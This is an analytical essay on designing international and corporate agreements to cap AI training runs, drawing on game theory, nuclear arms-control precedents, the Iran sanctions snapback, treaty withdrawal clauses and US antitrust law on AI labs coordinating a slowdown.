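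A simple game shows how the problem can spread from the last year to earlier ones. Suppose A and D are rival states that have agreed to cap their training runs for exactly five years. Each year, each state chooses whether to keep to the cap or race, and both choose at the same time.

| | D keeps to the cap | D races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the cap | Each gains $3 billion | A gains nothing, D gains $4 billion |
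| A races | A gains $4 billion, D gains nothing | Each gains $1 billion |

In the fifth year, A is $1 billion better off if it races, whatever D does. The same is true of D, so both race. In the fourth year, A might keep to the cap if it feared that D would otherwise retaliate in the fifth, but D is going to race in the fifth year anyway. Both therefore race in the fourth year too, and the same reasoning applies to the third, second and first years. Each earns $5 billion over the five years, when each could have earned $15 billion if both had kept to the cap.

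Real states are unlikely to stop cooperating on the first day. In 1982 the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that cooperation can last until near the end if each side sees even a small chance that the other will cooperate for as long as its partner does.

An uncertain end also helps keep the parties to the cap. Suppose the agreement has no fixed term but has some chance each year of continuing for another. If A races now, it gains an extra $1 billion this year, but D then races in every later year, which costs A $2 billion a year. Keeping to the cap is worthwhile for A if the chance of continuing is at least one in three. If racing alone brought $10 billion instead of $4 billion, the chance would have to be at least 78%. If A expected its lead to be permanent, it would have little reason to fear D's retaliation.

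Members can hold the renewal vote early, say in the third year of a five-year term, so that they rarely face an end date that is both certain and close. But if the vote fails, they will have two years left under a cap that nobody expects to last. Raising the cap in small steps, as Finke proposes, should also help, because members would gain less from being ready on any particular day.

### START and New START

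The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* in 1991 to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in December 1994 and ran for 15 years. The treaty required the parties to meet at least a year before it expired to consider a five-year extension, and let them extend it again every five years after that.

They wanted a new treaty instead, but had not finished it when START expired on 5 December 2009. The Washington Times (2009) reported that negotiators had worked for weeks on a temporary agreement to continue verification but had missed the deadline. The two governments promised only to keep working "in the spirit of" the old treaty. For the next 14 months, neither side had a legal right to inspect the other's weapons. A 2002 treaty still required both to cut their deployed warheads by the end of 2012, but it did not provide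 for inspections.

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. Its initial term was ten years, and the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* allowed an extension of up to five more. The two countries agreed to the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

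The inspections ended long before the limits did. Both sides stopped them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to restart them. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. NTI's *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from a nuclear-risk nonprofit, says American officials never detected a Russian breakout. However, for three consecutive years they could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit.

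In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted a new and better treaty. The United States also wants China to join one, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). In November the three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026).

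DeCamp found no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers since the treaty expired, although the simple game would predict a race. The threat of retaliation probably explains part of this. Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned that Russia could add warheads faster if the United States began expanding its deployed force. In the game nothing follows the fifth year, but the two countries could still punish each other after the treaty ended. This is less reassuring for AI, because a few hundred more warheads would not stop the other side from striking back, while a state might hope that a few months' lead in AI would become permanent.

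START's members could extend it as many times as they wanted but never did. New START's members had used their only extension by 2021, so in 2026 they needed a new agreement even to keep the same terms. An AI treaty could allow repeated extensions and require inspections to continue for a year or two after the limits end, so that each side could still check what the other was training if negotiations ran late.

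### The Iran snapback

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, including those of the UN Security Council. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Some of them worried about what would happen if Iran broke its promises, because new sanctions would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and any of the five permanent members, including Russia and China, could veto them.

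The negotiators solved this by making the Council vote on the relief instead. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. That resolution also needed nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back alone by complaining and then vetoing the relief. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it. The deal required the complaining state to go through a dispute procedure first, and Galbraith calculates that the whole process would take at least 65 days.

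The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020. It argued in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Most Council members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. France told the Council that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits and had restricted inspections. China blamed the United States for leaving the deal and depriving Iran of its economic benefits. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so no veto was necessary.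 A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to extend the relief failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned when the 30-day period ended on 27 September.

As intended, Russia and China could not block the clause. But it did not stop Iran from breaking the limits for years beforehand, perhaps because American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran stood to lose. Russia and China dispute that the snapback was valid. The United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, the record of a later Council meeting, shows China and Britain still arguing about it. The sanctions are therefore weakest in the countries most opposed to restoring them.

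The right to trigger the snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. The three European countries had offered to support an extension if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. When Iran did not meet these conditions, they had to trigger the snapback before the right expired or lose the option.

### What an AI snapback would need

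Suppose states A, B, C and D raise their cap on training runs, and D later concludes that the larger models are dangerous. If lowering the cap again is a major decision, A can block it with its 52%, even if B, C and D all vote for it. Under a snapback, if D complained, the old cap would return unless the members voted to keep the higher one. That vote would need A and two allies, so C and D together could restore the old cap. Galbraith argues that such clauses make hesitant states more willing to approve a resolution. Similarly, D might agree to a higher cap sooner if it knew that A alone could not make the change permanent.

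The members could restore a limit on future training runs, but not on weights already published. Even for training, 30 days may be too long, because A could finish a run while the others prepared to vote. The agreement should therefore pause runs above the old cap as soon as a member complains. A mistaken complaint would be expensive, because the consortium's $40 billion cluster would lose about $660 million in book value in 30 days, though A could still use it for smaller runs.

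That drawback is a reason to require more than a member's belief that something is wrong, which was enough under Resolution 2231. The consortium could require D to name a broken rule or a failed safety test. Galbraith would usually require more than a complaint by a single state. In the example consortium, letting one member complain but requiring two to restore the cap seems a reasonable compromise.

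The old cap must also take effect even if A rejects the result, as Russia and China did in 2025. Finke mentions proposals under which states would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop development by withholding them. If the vote to keep the higher cap failed, the members could similarly withhold the regular chip codes for runs above the old cap. These are the same codes that would guard their cluster against a seizure by A.

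The agreement should say that a member loses the right to complain when it leaves. Such a clause would have prevented the American dispute of 2020. For members that stay, the right should last as long as the higher cap does. Otherwise D might complain only because its right to do so was about to expire.

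## Can a member be allowed to leave an agreement that limits dangerous AI?

When a member leaves an agreement that limits AI, the limit no longer applies to that member. This is worse than a member leaving a shared business, where the others mainly lose money. If one member leaves and trains a dangerous model, the others face the danger they signed the agreement to avoid. But states may refuse to sign an agreement they can never leave.

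### Joining and staying

Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that an easy way out makes more states willing to ratify a treaty and may let them accept stricter rules. But it also tempts them to leave, or threaten to, whenever the rules become inconvenient, and states that expect this put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, states may not sign at all, or they may sign and then cheat.

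Suppose D expects to gain $4 billion from a limit on AI if all goes well, but sees a 10% chance that the limit will turn out badly, in which case D would lose $50 billion if it had to stay and $5 billion if it could leave. Without an exit clause, D expects to lose $1.4 billion on average, so it does not sign. With one, it expects to gain $3.1 billion. But A, B and C can use the clause too. Suppose that, when the limit suits D, there is a 30% chance that one of the others leaves and starts a race, so that D loses $10 billion instead of gaining $4 billion. D then expects to lose about $0.7 billion, and again it does not sign.

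A long notice period may ease this conflict. According to the theory summarised in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), it lets a member leave while protecting the others from a sudden departure.

States leave treaties more often than most lawyers had assumed. Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 on, a state left one every ten days on average. But only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any member, and many exits were routine, such as replacing an old labour convention with a newer one. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a state would leave an agreement limiting weapons or AI. They also omit threats to leave, as when the United States gave notice that it was leaving a convention on airlines' liability, got the changes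 it wanted and withdrew the notice.

In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60% had an exit clause, as Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Human rights treaties almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found exit clauses in 70% of a later sample.

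The usual notice period is six or 12 months. Koremenos and Nau found longer periods in treaties with an enforcement problem, meaning that each member would gain by cheating while the others complied. A limit on AI has this problem to an unusual degree, so their finding favours a long notice period. However, the finding shows only what negotiators chose, and longer notice may not have stopped any member from leaving.

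### Two drafts

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their November 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and restrict research that would make training more efficient. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that other states could join later. Finke assumes a similar cap on computing power but proposes very different terms for leaving.

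| | Draft treaty (2025) | Finke's proposal (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Reason for leaving | Extraordinary events that endanger the state's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties during notice | Help to certify that it cannot build dangerous AI; give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None beyond the ordinary limit |
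| After leaving | Other states may still act to stop it | No special terms |

The best argument for the draft treaty is that it addresses what a state is able to do, whether or not the state is a member. A government that dislikes the inspections or the Council can leave without alarming other states, provided it also gives up the means to build superintelligence. If it tries to build it anyway, the other states may take "protective actions". These would normally start with sanctions but could escalate to sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Spelling this out in advance makes a state less likely to leave because it has underestimated the response.

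But a state willing to give up its chips has little reason to leave, and a state will not hand them over if it is leaving in order to race. The Oxford blueprint estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. To leave on these terms, the United States would have to destroy most of that capacity or move it abroad to places the Council approved. The Senate would probably recognize that this is close to having no exit.

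Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. If the member had to wait a year, it might break the agreement instead. A lawful exit is better because everyone can see it coming. Four months is short but not unheard of, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

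This reasoning is weak because an outsider who catches up is a problem for every member. The members could raise the cap together in a few weeks without anyone leaving, so a member's right to leave on its own matters only if the others refuse. The four months are also based on how fast an outsider could build. A member that leaves already has its data centres, and the remaining members may be the ones who need time to build.

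### What each notice period buys

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better training methods increase what the same chips can do about sixfold a year. At that rate, they can do 1.8 times as much after four months.

A longer notice period therefore gives the other members more time, but it also makes the leaver's first unrestricted training run more powerful. Finke acknowledges that a cap on computing power alone would not slow this increase. The draft treaty's research restrictions might slow it if inspectors could enforce them, but enforcement is difficult because an engineer can memorize a better method.

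A twelve-month notice period is useful only if the remaining members act during it. They could require the departing member to disable a quarter of its large clusters every three months. If it refused at the first deadline, they would have nine months left to impose sanctions, prepare their own training runs or negotiate. With four months' notice and monthly deadlines, the same refusal would leave them three months, which is less time than anyone has yet taken to build a new data centre.

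The member in the lead usually has the most reason to leave. A common cap holds every state to the same model size, so the one with the most chips gives up the most. If the United States has 75% of the capacity and China 15%, the United States could run a training job five times as large on the day it left. China would need nearly 11 months of progress in methods to make up for that, even if American methods did not improve. Finke also puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Leaving would therefore start a race that the leader can expect to win and a follower would probably lose.

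A follower might still leave if it thought the leader was cheating, or if it wanted a weapon to deter stronger states. A leader that feared the technology would have less reason to leave, because it wouldn't benefit from being the first to build a system nobody can control.

The agreement can at least prevent a departing member from getting a head start. If A gives notice and D waits six weeks to give its own, A can train without limit for six weeks while D is still bound. A simple remedy is to let D's notice expire on the same day as A's. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, went further by ending for all members two years after any one of them gave notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended at the end of 1936. For AI, it seems better to let the other members choose whether to leave, since B and C may want to keep the limit between themselves.

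A twelve-month notice period is probably better, with a fast vote on raising the cap to deal with outsiders. Four months' notice suits an unforeseeable emergency, but it leaves the other members badly exposed to a leader that has planned its departure.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and identify the events. Scher and colleagues use almost the same test. Helfer points out that arms control treaties generally let the departing state judge whether such events have occurred.

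North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave almost immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members have never accepted the withdrawal as valid. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and although the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, North Korea has kept its weapons.

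An AI agreement could easily prevent the dispute over the single day. Under the general law of treaties, a state may revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. The agreement could add that a suspended notice lapses, so a state that still wants to leave must give new notice and wait the full notice period. This would also make notices less useful as threats.

The more serious problem is that North Korea had run its reactor and extracted plutonium from the used fuel while it was a member. Most of the work was already done, so requiring three months' notice made little difference. An AI agreement has the same problem, because chips that lawfully run a hospital's model one day can train a new model the next. That is a good reason to deal with the chips before the exit takes effect, as the draft treaty does.

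### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to attack and then block the other's retaliation. The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave with six months' notice under the same test of extraordinary events. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty kept the country from developing defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states.

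This is the closer precedent for AI. The member that left had the better technology, followed the procedure and faced no serious legal challenge. It left because of a threat from outside the treaty, much as in Finke's scenario. But a defence built against a few missiles from a small state may also weaken a rival's deterrent. Similarly, a model trained to stay ahead of an outsider would also put its owner further ahead of the other members.

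Leaving did some damage. The day after the exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear treaty that had never taken effect. The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds more generally that after a state leaves a treaty registered with the United Nations, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. The damage was bearable, though. Three weeks before the exit, the American and Russian presidents had signed a new treaty on warheads. A state that expects a decisive lead in AI would probably accept some damage of this kind.

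### Can duties outlast membership?

By default, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to follow it, but the treaty can say otherwise. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after a state leaves, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. Italy left one of these, the Energy Charter Treaty, in 2016. A British oil company still sued Italy the next year over a drilling ban, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to Italy's exit.

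So a state can owe duties after it leaves an agreement, but enforcing them is a separate problem. An investor can sue the state for money and try to seize its property, whereas an AI agreement needs the state to refrain from doing something.

Another approach is to delay the exit. If a state gives notice under the Geneva Conventions while it is at war, the notice does not take effect until peace is concluded. An AI agreement could likewise keep the limit in force until inspectors certify that the leaver has disabled its clusters. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires cooperation during the 12 months but does not make the exit wait for it. A state that locked the inspectors out would therefore be free of the limit after 12 months, though it would still be responsible for that breach, since leaving does not excuse earlier violations, as Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom*.

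The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty between some states cannot override that. Scher and colleagues argue that self-defence may have to begin before superintelligence exists. Many lawyers would reject this, or accept it only when an attack was imminent. Under the draft, members promise not to treat protective actions as provocation, but a state that has left could say the promise no longer binds it.

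The sanctions against North Korea are cited as a precedent for acting against a state after it has withdrawn. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and the United States and China can each veto any against themselves. Both also have nuclear weapons, which makes a threat to bomb their data centres hard to believe. Threats of sanctions or bombing would therefore work best against the states least able to build superintelligence.

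Controls built into chips would depend less on the departing member's goodwill. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. They leave both out of the draft. With such licences, the notice period would matter much less, because the other members could stop the departing member's chips on the day it left. But the leading member would have to install the controls while it still wanted to stay, and it has the most computing power to lose.

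### Labs that agree in public

Unlike a treaty, an agreement between companies may violate competition law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement the same day. Amodei wanted the American government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

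Six days later, four subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*. The subscribers argue that the companies violated the American ban on agreements that restrain trade by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want an injunction and triple damages. Their evidence is press reports and the executives' own statements, including one in which OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

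No ruling seems to have settled by early December whether an essay and some replies amount to an agreement. An antitrust waiver looks unlikely for now. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

If one of the four companies decided to speed up again, it would have no agreement to leave. The companies' statements set no common limit, notice period or duty to tell the others. Rivals could not distinguish the change from an ordinary product launch, and they would have no contract to enforce.

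Leaving would have legal effect only if the subscribers won their case. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that a company can withdraw from an illegal agreement by acting against its aim and making this known to the other participants, though it remains liable for what happened before. Suppose a slowdown had reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $2 a month each for a year. The loss would be $240 million, the triple damages would be $720 million, and the subscribers could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. Each lab would then have a strong legal reason to break the slowdown publicly and soon.

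The labs could reply that a slower pace makes their products safer. An American engineers' society used a similar argument in the 1970s to defend its ban on competitive bidding, saying that low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Courts are more lenient towards shared technical standards and usually weigh their benefits against their harms.

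### What competitors may still owe each other

Suppose A, B, C and D are competing labs with a joint safety project, and D leaves. American courts are more likely to accept a restriction if a legitimate project needs it and it goes no further than necessary. They would therefore probably treat D's possible duties as follows.

| Duty after D leaves | Likely treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
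| Keep the project's weights and methods secret | Usually acceptable |
| Warn the others about thefts and dangerous behaviour in models | Probably acceptable, if the warnings omit prices and launch plans |
| Run agreed safety tests, then decide alone whether to release | Probably acceptable |
| Not hire the others' engineers for a year | Risky, unless narrow and necessary for the project |
| Keep training runs below a cap, or delay releases | Probably illegal without a law or an exemption |

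The labs are therefore least able to promise each other the duty that matters most for a limit on dangerous AI. European rules are not much more helpful. Under the European Commission's guidance, a joint venture's parent companies may promise not to compete with it, but only while the venture lasts. A company that has sold its share would normally be free to compete.

The labs can reduce their risk a little by notifying the American authorities of a joint research project within 90 days. A law first passed in 1984 then limits damages for the conduct they disclose to the actual loss, which in the example would be $240 million instead of $720 million. But an agreement to train more slowly is hard to describe as joint research.

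A legislature could impose the cap instead. Each lab would then be obeying a statute, not a promise to its rivals that a court could strike down. A lab could not leave by giving notice, and would stay under the cap until its government changed the law. Even the subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Huamani.
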